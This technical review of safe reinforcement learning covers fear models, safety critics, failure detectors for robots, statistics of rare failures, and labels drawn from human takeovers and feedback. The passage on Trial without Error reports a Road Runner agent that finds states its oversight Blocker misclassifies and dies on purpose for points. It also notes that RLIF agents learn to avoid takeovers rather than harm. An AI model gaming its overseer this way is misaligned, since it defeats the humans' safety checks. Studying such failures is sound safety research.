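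In the simplest test, an agent on a hill earns more reward the higher it stands but falls off if it goes too far. A good policy only has to turn back near the top. The DQN soon learned to do so, but after further training it always moved towards the edge.

Intrinsic Fear adds a second network, the fear model, and works as follows:

1. When an episode ends in a catastrophe, the algorithm puts the last $k_r$ states into a danger buffer and the earlier ones into a safe buffer. The number $k_r$ is called the fear radius.
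2. After every move, the fear model trains on a batch of states. Half come from the danger buffer, with the label 1, and half from the safe buffer, with the label 0. Its output for a state, $F(s)$, lies between 0 and 1.
3. The DQN trains towards a target that is lower when the next state looks dangerous:

$$y = r + \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - \lambda F(s')$$

The fear factor $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Increasing it gradually from zero made training more stable. Catastrophes are rare enough that the danger buffer can keep every example, so the fear model does not forget them.

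Such a penalty might make the agent too timid, but Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on the loss. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best policy for the original task, $\pi^*$, spends at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of its time in the danger zone. The penalty then costs this policy at most $\lambda\epsilon$ per step on average. The best policy for the penalised task, $\tilde\pi$, does at least as well on that task, and removing the penalty can only raise its score. Therefore

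$$\eta(\tilde\pi) \ge \eta(\pi^*) - \lambda\epsilon$$

where $\eta$ is the average reward per step in the original task.

This guarantee can be weak. On the hill, the researchers set $\lambda$ to 40. If the best policy spends 1% of its time in the danger zone, the bound allows the agent to lose 0.4 of a maximum reward of 1 per step, and at 2.5% it allows the agent to lose all of it. The guarantee also assumes a correct fear model. A second theorem shows that the extra loss from a learned model shrinks as the number of examples grows. But that theorem weights errors by how often the policy visits each state, whereas the algorithm trains on equal numbers of danger and safe states.

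The choice of radius mattered a great deal in Cart-Pole, where a moving cart has to balance a pole. The researchers first tried a short radius, and some agents survived for millions of steps while others had many catastrophes. In the bad runs, the fear model gave a non-zero output for exactly the five moves before the pole fell. By then it was too late to save the pole, so the labels covered only unrecoverable states. In better runs, the output was often between 0.1 and 0.5, and the researchers suspect this gradual warning helped the agent learn. They settled on a radius of 20.

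A delivery robot's radius would therefore have to be longer than its stopping time. But if the radius is much longer, the danger zone also includes harmless approaches to the stairs, which increases $\epsilon$ and weakens the guarantee.

Agents with Intrinsic Fear stopped falling off the hill within 14 runs. They also scored more than ordinary DQNs in the video games Asteroids and Seaquest. They died less often than the DQNs in Asteroids, but about as often in Seaquest. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the Seaquest agents may have accepted deaths in exchange for points.

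### How safety critics replaced the fear model

Intrinsic Fear is now mainly of historical interest. In 2020, *Learning to be Safe* and *Recovery RL* replaced its fixed radius with a safety critic's backward updates. They also used the critic's estimate to block or override dangerous actions, which a reward penalty cannot do.

In *Learning to be Safe*, the agent samples several actions at each step and discards those whose estimated hazard exceeds a threshold. If all of them exceed it, the agent takes the one with the lowest estimate.

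The researchers found that old data can make a critic too pessimistic. Early in training, a cautious action may precede a fall because the agent acts at random afterwards. A critic trained on this data rates the cautious action as dangerous. They therefore trained the critic on a small set of recent episodes, collected by a policy that already avoided the actions the critic rejected.

Intrinsic Fear is more prone to this problem because its danger buffer never discards anything. A state where an early policy failed keeps its danger label even after a better policy can pass through it safely. But deleting old labels brings back the forgetting that the buffer was meant to prevent. A small buffer of recent trajectories has a similar weakness, since a policy that has become safe adds few new failures.

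*Recovery RL* partly solves this problem. It keeps its original failure records, but calculates each target using the next actions that the current policy would choose. It then uses an old record only as evidence that an action led from one state to another, which remains true when the policy changes. This works only if the records include the kinds of action that the current policy takes, because the critic has to extrapolate for any others.

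Those original records came from deliberate failures. In the navigation tasks, for example, the researchers steered the agent towards the nearest obstacle. In a simulated task of pulling a block out from among others, they supplied 20,000 recorded steps, but 1,000 were enough for good performance. Removing this initial training made the results much worse, while stopping later updates had a smaller effect.

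They also tested the method on a da Vinci surgical research robot, which had to reach a target without touching obstacles and saw them only through an overhead camera. Over three runs, its ratio of successes to collisions was about three times that of the next best method. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred, so the critic had evidently detected the danger but the recovery policy had failed to avoid it.

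*Learning to be Safe* reports results only from simulation. A four-legged robot learning to run faster fell in around 5% of attempts, about a third as often as one without a critic. In a navigation task, an agent with a threshold of 0.2 crossed a narrow bridge between two lava pits, while one with a threshold of 0.05 took the longer way round.

The accompanying safety proof relies on strong assumptions. The critic must be exact, its training data must cover every state and action that the agent meets later, and any action that can lead directly to a failure must do so with a probability above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, the proof therefore does not apply to a floor where the delivery robot has a 1% chance of slipping.

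### Correcting for balanced training data

A classifier that trains on 99 safe states for every dangerous one can achieve 99% accuracy by labeling every state safe. Training a fear model on equal numbers of safe and dangerous states avoids this problem, but it also fits the model to data in which half the states are dangerous, so its output isn't a hazard probability.

Bayes' rule gives the correction. Let $q$ be the classifier's output and $b$ the base rate, here the true share of danger states. Under balanced training, an ideal classifier's odds equal the ratio of how common the state is in each group:

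$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{P(s \mid \text{danger})}{P(s \mid \text{safe})}$$

The true odds also depend on how common the groups are:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{q}{1-q} \cdot \frac{b}{1-b} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = \frac{qb}{qb + (1-q)(1-b)}$$

With a base rate of 1%, an output of 0.9 corresponds to

$$p = \frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.99} = \frac{0.009}{0.108} \approx 0.08$$

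| Classifier output | Hazard probability, base rate 1% | Hazard probability, base rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.009 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 0.999 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

The correction doesn't change the order of the states, so it makes no difference to a program that only picks the safest of several actions. It matters when an engineer sets a probability threshold. It also changes the shape of a penalty such as $\lambda F(s)$, because an output of 0.5 shrinks by a factor of 50 while one of 0.999 hardly changes.

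The base rate has to come from unbalanced records, and it decreases as the policy improves. The formula also assumes that dangerous states in the training data resemble the ones the robot meets now. If a new policy has eliminated falls on the stairs but still collides with people, updating $b$ alone won't correct the estimate.

### Contrastive risk prediction

Balanced training has another difficulty, which is finding states that deserve the label "safe". A trip may have ended well only because somebody stepped out of the way. Zhang and Guo (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, avoid certifying any state as safe. Their classifier compares steps from trips that ended in a failure with steps from all trips, including the failed ones. With $b$ now standing for the share of unsafe trips, its ideal output is

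$$F(s,a) = \frac{P(s,a \mid \text{unsafe})\,b}{P(s,a \mid \text{unsafe})\,b + P(s,a)}$$

Rearranging this with Bayes' rule gives the hazard probability:

$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid s,a) = \frac{P(s,a \mid \text{unsafe})\,b}{P(s,a)} = \frac{F(s,a)}{1 - F(s,a)}$$

Suppose 1% of trips are unsafe, and a certain fast turn is 8.3 times as common in unsafe trips as in trips overall. Then $F$ is 0.077 and the hazard probability is 0.083. Because the hazard probability cannot exceed 1, $F$ cannot exceed 0.5, and Zhang and Guo cap the classifier's output at 0.5.

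The method still depends on the base rate, because the training objective weights the unsafe examples by $b$. If a programmer instead draws equal numbers from the two groups, every estimate is too large by a factor of $1/b$. With a base rate of 1%, a turn with an average risk of failure, also 1%, would get an estimate of 100%.

The published procedure also stores only the last state and action before each violation as an unsafe example, although the formula refers to all the steps of an unsafe trip. The classifier therefore learns mostly what the final moment looks like. Lipton and colleagues' experience with Cart-Pole suggests that recognizing danger only then may be too late for some robots.

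The agent receives a penalty in proportion to its predicted risk, and the algorithm ends an episode when that risk exceeds 0.9. Ending the episode prevents an accident, but there is then no record of whether one would have happened, so later training cannot directly correct a false alarm. On four simulated robots, the method earned high rewards with few violations and clearly outperformed two constraint-based methods. Compared with a method that uses a learned model of the robot's movements, it did slightly worse on two robots and better on the other two.

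### Failure predictors for general-purpose robots

Recent work has returned to classifiers trained on recorded outcomes for vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. *SAFE* (2025) reports that these models typically succeed on only 30% to 60% of new tasks, so failures are common, and most are no worse than a dropped object.

*SAFE* predicts failure from the model's internal features, which are the numbers in its final layer. The paper found that these features fell into a similar region whenever a run was failing, even across different tasks. It trained two small networks on the features, labeling every step of a run 1 if the robot failed the task and 0 if it succeeded. One network processes the steps in order and has a memory. The other scores each step separately and adds up the scores, so its total can only rise during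 a run and is not a probability.

Across four simulated settings, the network without memory scored a failed run higher than a successful one 78% of the time on new tasks. Guessing would give 50%, and the best comparison method, which measured the distance to stored examples, reached 74%. The researchers also collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks on a real robot arm. Balancing each task stops a detector from doing well just by recognising difficult tasks, but it also means the scores need correcting before they can be used as probabilities.

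These results provide little evidence about whether a warning comes in time, because they use the highest score from the whole run. In two of the real-robot examples, the alarm came after the robot had frozen or dropped the object. The method for setting the threshold limits how many successful runs raise a false alarm, but not how many failures the detector misses.

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems. Its detector passes features from a middle layer through a network with memory and adds only 0.12 milliseconds per step. The researchers used a vision-language model to label, from video, when each failed run went wrong. They then measured the share of failures the detector caught by that time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%. An alarm that went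 off at random at the start of a run would score about 20%.

They also compared four ways of labeling failed runs. The table shows the results on a simulated benchmark with a wide range of tasks, where the new tasks required a skill absent from training.

| Steps of a failed run with the label 1 | Familiar tasks | New skill |
|---|---|---|
| every step up to the failure, with later steps left out | 67.8% | 39.0% |
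| every step, including those after the failure | 52.1% | 21.6% |
| the last 2.4 seconds before the failure, with later steps left out | 46.4% | 25.5% |
| the last 2.4 seconds and everything after the failure | 30.6% | 17.0% |

The second row uses the same labels as *SAFE*, and the third resembles Intrinsic Fear. Leaving out the steps after the failure helps because those steps show what a run looks like once it has failed, which doesn't help predict a failure. The short window probably does badly because many of these failures begin early. In 37% of them, the robot acted on the wrong object, and it may have been heading for that object from the start. The choice of labels made less difference on a smaller benchmark.

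On a real robot, Podolinsky and colleagues' detector lost nearly all of its advantage over earlier detectors. On new tasks, it scored 25.8% and their version of *SAFE* with memory scored 25.1%, both only a little above chance. When the researchers moved the failure times one second later, *SAFE* scored higher than their detector.

The method for setting the threshold is meant to guarantee both a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum rate of timely warnings, and it gives no threshold if the data cannot support both. With false alarms limited to 20%, it could guarantee timely warnings for only 35% of failures, and it gave a threshold in half of the 14 tests. On familiar tasks, the detector did better than the guarantee, catching 58% of failures in time with 10% false alarms. On new tasks, where the guarantee does not formally apply, it missed the 35% target in three of the seven tests that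 had a threshold.

These guarantees also imply that at least 71% of alarms are real, but that figure depends on the benchmark's failure rate of about 58%. If only 1% of runs failed, the same two guarantees would guarantee only that at least 1.7% of alarms were real. A detector that works well for a robot that fails often can therefore give mostly false alarms once the robot becomes reliable.

### Failing a task and causing harm

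A robot can fail its task without harming anything. In Podolinsky and colleagues' real-robot tests, 254 of 399 runs failed. In 57% of the failures the robot never got a secure grip on the object, and in 12% it got stuck. Only 9% were classified as knocking over, pushing away or dropping something, and the objects involved were things like toy blocks.

A successful run can also cause harm. For example, the delivery robot might knock someone's ankle and then deliver its box. To estimate hazard probability, each run must therefore be labeled by whether it entered the unsafe set, regardless of task success.

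Predicting the type of failure could help separate harmful failures from harmless ones. Podolinsky and colleagues' detector predicts which of five types a failure is, but on new real-robot tasks it was right 21.7% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

### How many runs without a failure are enough

Failures that cause serious harm should be rare, which makes them hard to learn from and their absence hard to interpret. If a robot has a failure probability of $p$ per run, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

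$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. If one failure occurs, it takes about 47,000 runs. The building manager who tolerates one fall in 100,000 trips would need 300,000 trips without a fall, which would take over 16 years at 50 trips a day. By the same calculation, the 20 successes in 20 trials with the infrared camera and the pan of wax rule out only failure rates above about 14%.

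The independence of the observations is as important as the number of runs. Five danger states from the same fall provide less information than one state from each of five falls. Thirty thousand runs on a dry floor provide almost no information about how likely a failure is on a wet one.

Estimating a hazard probability for each state takes far more data than estimating one rate for the whole robot. Suppose an engineer divides the robot's situations into 1,000 combinations of position, speed and load. To show with 95% confidence that the hazard probability in one combination is below 1 in 10,000, the robot must pass through it about 30,000 times without a failure. Testing all 1,000 this way takes about 30 million passes if the robot visits them equally often. Some of the 1,000 upper limits could still be wrong by chance. For 95% confidence that all of them are correct, each combination needs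 about 99,000 passes without a failure. A careful robot rarely visits the most dangerous combinations, so those would take the longest to test.

A learned critic needs less data because it assumes that similar states have similar hazards. This assumption may be reasonable along an empty corridor, but at the top of the stairs, states a few centimetres apart can have very different hazards. Researchers can deliberately produce rare failures in a simulator without risking real ones on a physical robot.

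The count also applies only to the policy that produced the runs. Suppose a car company wants to show that its self-driving cars cause fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles. It needs about 300 million miles without a fatal crash, or six years of driving for a fleet of 1,000 cars that each cover 50,000 miles a year. If the company changes the driving software in the third year, the earlier miles were driven under a policy that is no longer in use. To use them as evidence for the new policy, the company must argue that the update made no dangerous situation worse, and it cannot establish that from the crash-free miles alone.

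## Labels from people who watch, stop or correct the agent

Someone walking beside the delivery robot can press a stop button when it turns towards the stairs. This gives the engineer a hazard label without the robot falling. The label's usefulness depends on the person's judgement, reaction time and patience.

### A human overseer in three Atari games

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested whether this kind of supervision could let an agent learn without a single catastrophe. They left the definition to the overseer: a catastrophe is any action that this person finds unacceptable, even at the start of training. Their scheme has four steps:

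1. The agent proposes an action. If the overseer considers it catastrophic, they send a safe action to the game instead, and the agent receives a penalty in place of its reward.
2. The software stores every state and proposed action, with the label 1 if the overseer blocked the action and 0 if not.
3. A neural network called the Blocker trains on these labels to imitate the overseer. Its threshold starts very low, so that it blocks too much, and rises only until the agent is able to learn the game.
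4. The overseer leaves. The Blocker then checks every action for as long as the agent runs.

Two of the researchers acted as overseers. They watched every frame for about 4.5 hours, with the games slowed down. The Blocker then supervised for 12 to 24 hours at full speed. In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it was shooting the agent's own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner, it was losing a life on the first level.

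An overseer could prevent all of these by correcting the agent at the last moment. Losing a point in Pong is different because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier. The researchers avoided catastrophes of that kind, so their results provide little evidence about a robot that needs several seconds to brake.

Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the scheme, agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe when the researchers applied it to other agents, including one previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

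An agent that received the penalty but faced no Blocker never completely stopped causing catastrophes. To find out why, Saunders and colleagues counted how often a trained Pong agent still attempted them. It made 0.012 attempts per episode while it kept learning and 0.003 after they switched learning off. This suggests the same forgetting that Lipton and colleagues found, which is why the Blocker has to stay in place.

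Blocking worked less well in Road Runner, where an agent can earn more points by dying at the right moment, because it then replays part of the first level instead of struggling with the second. An early Blocker kept deaths low at first. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for the coyote to kill it. The Blocker presumably misclassified this position because it looked unlike the others, and the death rate rose almost to the level of an agent without oversight. The agent had a reason to keep searching for states that the Blocker misclassified, since finding one raised its score.

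The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames of training data. After retraining, the average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, which is still one death every 10,000 frames. An agent without oversight died at a rate of 0.005 per frame.

### The price of a label

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time, $C$, as a product of three numbers:

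$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

Here $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs per observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of example catastrophes the Blocker needs.

| | Pong, untrained agent | Pong, careful agent |
|---|---|---|
| time per observation | 0.8 s | 0.8 s |
| observations per catastrophe | 166 | 100,000 |
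| catastrophes needed | 120 | 120 |
| total | about 4 hours | about 110 days |

The work would take 110 days if somebody watched around the clock, or 333 days at eight hours a day. The ratio of 100,000 is realistic, because the Pong agent reached about that level once it had learned to avoid the forbidden zone. As an agent gets safer, a person therefore has to watch it for longer to get each new label.

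The 120 examples were enough because the catastrophe was simple. Recognising a dangerous approach to a staircase, in changing light and with people in the way, would probably take many more. People also cannot label each observation much faster, since the researchers estimate that a human needs at least about a tenth of a second. They estimate that an agent might need 100 million frames to find all the rooms with ledges in the game Montezuma's Revenge, and that overseeing it would take at least a year.

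The remaining factor is the number of observations per catastrophe. To reduce it, the researchers suggest using agents that look for catastrophes early on, or calling the overseer only when the agent nears a dangerous or unfamiliar region. The second idea saves a lot of time, but the program that decides when to call must never miss a new kind of danger. The whole scheme also requires a person to have time to inspect each action before it happens, which is possible in a game that can be slowed down but not with a robot at the top of a staircase.

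### What a takeover label records

A takeover shows that somebody expected trouble, but it also prevents anyone from finding out whether the trouble would have come. Statisticians call such an observation censored because it was cut off before the outcome. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), a study of how drivers take back control from assistance systems, acknowledges that its data cannot establish how a conflict would have developed with the system still on. The cause of a recorded event can also be unclear, since the system may switch off after a driver's input, after a cancellation, or on its own.

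Suppose the delivery robot approaches the stairs 1,000 times and would fall on 50 of those occasions if nobody intervened. A supervisor stops it 200 times, including 48 of the 50, and it falls twice. The engineer's estimate depends entirely on how the takeovers count:

| Treatment of takeovers | Calculation | Estimated probability of a fall |
|---|---|---|
| as failures | 202 / 1,000 | 20.2% |
| as safe outcomes | 2 / 1,000 | 0.2% |
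| left out | 2 / 800 | 0.25% |
| true value without a supervisor | 50 / 1,000 | 5% |

Leaving out the takeovers doesn't work because supervisors stop the robot when it looks most dangerous, rather than at random. The 0.2% figure is correct for the combined policy of the robot and supervisor, but it would be badly wrong for a robot working alone.

People also take over for reasons unrelated to danger. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system in which an operator corrects a robot arm with a hand-held controller. The operator takes over when the arm is heading for an unrecoverable or undesirable state, but also when it is stuck and would waste time, and both kinds of takeover look the same in the data.

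HIL-SERL's developers also warn against long takeovers that end in success, because the learning algorithm then overestimates the value of the states where the takeovers began. A safety critic would similarly underestimate the danger of those states. If a supervisor always rescues the robot from the top step, every recorded trip through that state ends well, and the critic learns that the top step is safe.

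The absence of a takeover can also serve as a label. In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) trained a four-wheeled delivery robot in a 20-metre corridor with obstacles and pedestrians. Their algorithm pushes the value of an action towards −1 if the supervisor overrode it and towards +1 if the supervisor chose it. It treats unchallenged actions as acceptable and estimates their values from the states that followed.

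After about seven minutes of supervision, the robot passed all 20 tests in which a person suddenly stepped in front of it. It got past moving people in 18 of 20 attempts and fixed obstacles in 17 of 20. A policy that only copied a similar amount of human driving succeeded 12, 9 and 10 times out of 20 on the same three tests, respectively. These results are impressive for such short training with real people. But Peng and colleagues counted collisions and getting stuck as the same kind of failure, so the figures do not give a collision rate. Their method also depends on an attentive supervisor, because any danger the supervisor misses counts as acceptable behaviour.

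### Takeovers as negative reward

A person may take over too late to show where the danger began. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copied the driver would learn to brake hard at the last moment, when it should learn to avoid such situations.

RLIF (reinforcement learning from intervention feedback) therefore uses the takeover itself as the training signal. The step before a takeover has a reward of −1, and every other step has a reward of 0. The value of a state is then

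$$V^\pi(s) = -\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{1}[\text{takeover after step } t] \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

which is minus the expected discounted number of takeovers. Value updates carry the penalty back to earlier steps, as they do in a safety critic, so even a late takeover can teach the agent to turn away sooner.

This works only if people tend to take over when the agent acts badly. To test how much timing matters, the researchers simulated supervisors who intervened about 95% of the time when their own action was better than the agent's by a set amount, and about 5% of the time otherwise. They compared these with supervisors who intervened at random. The table shows the agents' final scores on a scale where a good reference expert scores 100.

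| Task | Supervisor's own score | Well-timed takeovers | Random takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| turning a pen with a robotic hand | about 90 | 88 | 43 |
| turning a pen with a robotic hand | about 10 | 64 | 28 |
| two-legged walking | about 110 | 109 | 107 |
| two-legged walking | about 20 | 103 | 19 |

When a skilled supervisor took over in the walking task, the timing of the takeover hardly mattered, presumably because the corrections were good examples. With a poor supervisor, nearly all the useful information was in the timing. People who could not do a task could therefore still teach it if they recognised mistakes. With a real operator, a robot arm learned to fit a peg into a tight hole with 100% success in about 20 minutes, and to unfold a cloth with 95% success.

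RLIF has a limitation as a source of safety costs that does not show up in these tasks. The agent's only reward signal comes from takeovers, so a robot that never moved would get a perfect score unless the supervisor also took over when it was idle. The supervisor therefore has to use takeovers both for danger and for lack of progress, which makes it impossible to set a budget for danger alone. A separate button for danwould solve this, but a busy supervisor would then have to choose between two buttons. The agent would also still learn to avoid takeovers rather than harm, so it would not learn to avoid harm that the supervisor cannot see.

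### Replaying a takeover in simulation

Self-driving car companies use simulation to estimate what would have happened if the safety driver had not taken over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how Waymo does this for each takeover. The simulation uses the recorded movements of the car and other road users up to the takeover, then predicts the next few seconds and checks for collisions and near-misses. Waymo considers the results "informative, but not definitive", partly because models of how people behave still need work.

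An imperfect replay can still greatly improve an estimate. Suppose an engineer replays the delivery robot's 200 takeovers, and the simulation predicts a fall in 45 of the 48 dangerous cases and 10 of the other 152. Adding the two real falls gives 57 in 1,000, or 5.7%, much closer to the true 5% than the earlier estimates.

*How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) specifies that a faithful replay should preserve what actually happened and change only what the new action directly affects. The task is to produce the video that the car's front camera would have recorded if the car had, for example, braked earlier. Researchers can check such a prediction in a simulated world where everyone else follows a fixed script, because they can rerun the scene with the other action. But a real pedestrian who notices that a car isn't braking may jump back, and this check would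 not show whether a model predicts that reaction correctly.

Replay can also help sort takeovers by cause. *DRARL* (2025) looks for nearby road users whose movements explain why a driver took over. If it finds any, it rebuilds the scene as an imagined environment where the driving policy practises. If it finds none, it treats the takeover as casual and discards it, which should remove many takeovers by nervous or bored drivers. However, the method represents the scene as a map and the movements of road users, so it might also discard a takeover prompted by ice on the road.

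### Fewer takeovers, fewer labels

Developers want fewer takeovers because each one takes up a person's time. With HIL-SERL, operators intervene often at first and less as the policy improves. In *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), software does most of the correcting. At each decision point, the software leaves control with the learning policy or hands it to one of two helpers. One steers the robot arm back towards a successful demonstration, and the other follows a programmed plan based on objects' estimated positions.

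| Task on the real robot arm | HIL-SERL: success, human control | UniIntervene++: success, human control |
|---|---|---|
| moving a ring | 83%, 39.2% | 88%, 0.30% |
| inserting a tube | 85%, 39.7% | 92%, 2.58% |
| inserting a USB plug | 90%, 51.7% | 97%, 0.96% |
| wiping a whiteboard | 85%, 63.1% | 87%, 0.01% |
| folding a towel | 75%, 76.6% | 85%, 0.00% |
| average | 84%, 54.0% | 90%, 0.77% |

"Human control" is the share of training steps on which a person moved the arm. The average fell from 54% to 0.77%, but across the five tasks the robot still had help on 56% of its training steps, nearly all of it from the software helpers.

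This success leaves few human takeovers to use as hazard labels. In the USB task, a person controlled the arm for only about 170 of roughly 18,000 steps, and several of those steps may belong to the same takeover. Towel folding produced almost no human labels. The automated takeovers are a poor substitute because the program picks the controller with the highest predicted task reward, after subtracting a small penalty for using a helper. A switch to a helper therefore suggests that the robot might fail its task, which doesn't necessarily mean there is danger.

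The few remaining human takeovers may be more informative than HIL-SERL's because they are more likely to indicate danger. Lin and colleagues report that people mostly took over early in training, when the immature policy could enter unsafe states, while the software handled routine corrections. But this means the labels mostly cover early mistakes, with hardly any for the mature policy's rarer and perhaps stranger ones.

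The delivery robot would have the same problem. At 50 trips a day, with a takeover on one trip in ten, a supervisor produces 120 labels in 24 days. Once takeovers happen on one trip in a thousand, the next 120 labels take more than six years. At that rate, a day without a takeover could mean that the robot is safe or that the supervisor has stopped paying attention.

### Dividing one verdict among many states

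People can also judge recordings, when they have time to think and safety doesn't depend on how quickly they react. If they judge only whole trips, the learning algorithm has to infer which seconds made a trip unsafe.

Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, propose a method called RLSF (reinforcement learning from safety feedback). An evaluator watches a trajectory, which the software splits into segments, and marks a segment unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe state. If each state and action has a probability $p(s,a)$ of being safe, the segment is safe with probability

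$$\prod_{t} p(s_t, a_t)$$

A program could in principle fit $p$ to the verdicts directly, but the product shrinks rapidly as the number of states grows. For 1,000 states that are each 99% likely to be safe, it is about 0.00004, and numbers this small make training unstable.

RLSF avoids the product by copying the verdict on a segment to every state in it. This turns the problem into ordinary classification with some wrong labels. Let $n_{\text{safe}}$ be how often a state and action appear in safe segments and $n_{\text{unsafe}}$ how often they appear in unsafe ones. The best estimate is then their safe share:

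$$p = \frac{n_{\text{safe}}}{n_{\text{safe}} + n_{\text{unsafe}}}$$

and the learned cost is 1 wherever $p$ is below one half.

Suppose the delivery robot makes 100 trips, and an evaluator marks ten of them unsafe because a wheel went over the stair edge. The robot visits the storeroom on every trip, so $p = 0.9$ there and the cost is 0. It reaches the edge only on the ten unsafe trips, so $p = 0$ and the cost is 1. It crosses a spot just before the edge on the ten unsafe trips and four safe ones, so $p \approx 0.29$ and the cost is 1, although the wheel has not yet gone over the edge.

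The learned cost can be too high but not too low. An unsafe state can never appear in a safe segment, so it always has a cost of 1, while some safe states may also be assigned a cost. Chirra and colleagues prove that a policy within budget on the learned cost is therefore within budget on the true cost, provided that the feedback is correct and covers every state. The overestimate can be useful, since a cost just before the stair edge acts as an early warning, but it can also make an agent so cautious that it achieves little.

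To save the evaluator's time, RLSF requests feedback only on trajectories that contain enough new states. It assigns each state a short binary code that similar states share, and counts a state as new if its code has not appeared in any earlier feedback. Queries then become rarer as the agent's behavior becomes routine. This method used about 1,950 queries on average and led to better results than choosing trajectories at random or by the classifier's uncertainty, with a budget of 2,000. Like García and Fernández's measure of risk, it depends only on unfamiliarity, so it would not prompt another query about a familiar state with misleading labels.

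In 7 of 11 simulated tasks, RLSF earned at least about 80% of the reward of the best run given the true cost. The learned cost also transferred to another robot. In a navigation task, a four-legged robot trained with a cost learned on a simple point-shaped robot earned a reward of 1.20, compared with 1.45 with the true cost. The total cost was close to the limit of 40 in both cases. This gives some support to Ray and colleagues' conjecture that a learned cost can be reused, at least when the task stays the same.

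The hardest tasks still needed a separate label for every state. In the navigation tasks with small obstacles, the agent touched the obstacles so briefly that labeling a longer segment was of little use. In the driving tasks, the untrained policy was so unsafe that nearly every longer segment would have been unsafe. At Pong's rate of 0.8 seconds per label, a person would need 13 minutes to label one trajectory of 1,000 steps. In these experiments, a script with access to the true cost did the labeling, so people didn't have to.

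### When the budget is unknown too

RLSF requires the designer to know the budget, but TraCeS, the method in *TRACES* (Low and Kumar, 2025), does not. It receives one label per trajectory or part of a trajectory, indicating whether the total cost stayed within a budget that it is never given.

A simple approach is to learn a cost for each step along with a budget, and to predict "unsafe" when the total cost exceeds the budget. But many combinations of costs and budget fit the labels equally well, because adding the same amount to the total cost and the budget doesn't change the prediction. This approach produced unsafe policies in several tasks.

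TraCeS instead follows the probability that the trajectory so far is safe, $P_t$, and measures how much each step changes it:

$$\Delta_t = \frac{P_t}{P_{t-1}}, \qquad P_T = \prod_{t=0}^{T} \Delta_t$$

with $P_{-1} = 1$. If a bump lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.38, that step has a factor of 0.4. A harmless step has a factor of 1, even late in a trip that is already unsafe. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so $-\ln \Delta_t$ can serve as a cost. To keep at least 90% of trajectories safe, the algorithm limits the expected sum to $-\ln 0.9$, or about 0.105. The model assumes that the probability never rises, because a later action cannot undo a violation.

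On 12 simulated tasks, the final policies all stayed within the true budget of 25 on average. The table compares two of them with RLSF, which was given the budget, and with an algorithm that was given both the budget and the cost.

| Task and method | Reward | True cost | Labeled trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, cost and budget known | 3,313 | 14.4 | none needed |
| Ant, RLSF | 2,221 | 5.8 | 9,036 |
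| Ant, TraCeS | 2,885 | 19.5 | 4,657 |
| Walker2d, cost and budget known | 2,682 | 10.3 | none needed |
| Walker2d, RLSF | 2,798 | 0.3 | 15,227 |
| Walker2d, TraCeS | 2,211 | 24.1 | 5,735 |

TraCeS often needed fewer labels than RLSF, though its rewards were not always higher. It still needed many for a human evaluator, who would take about 83 hours to label 5,000 trajectories at one minute each. As with RLSF, a script provided the labels, and the researchers first trained the model to about 95% accuracy on an existing dataset.

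The blame that TraCeS assigns depends on which steps changed the verdict, so it is not a hazard probability. Low and Kumar found that it usually peaks just after the total cost passes the limit of 25, with smaller peaks at other violations. If a robot bumps into 26 people, the model therefore assigns most of the blame to the last one or two bumps, even though the first did as much harm. This is enough to keep a policy within its budget, but it would mislead someone who wants to know which moments were dangerous.

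### Learning a cost from comparisons

Li and colleagues, whose annotators compare pairs of trajectories and also mark each one safe or unsafe, found another way in which a learned cost can go wrong. The usual model for comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, gives the probability that a person prefers trajectory 1 to trajectory 2 as

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(C_2 - C_1)}}$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are their total costs. This model is good at learning the order of trajectories but can badly misjudge the size of their costs.

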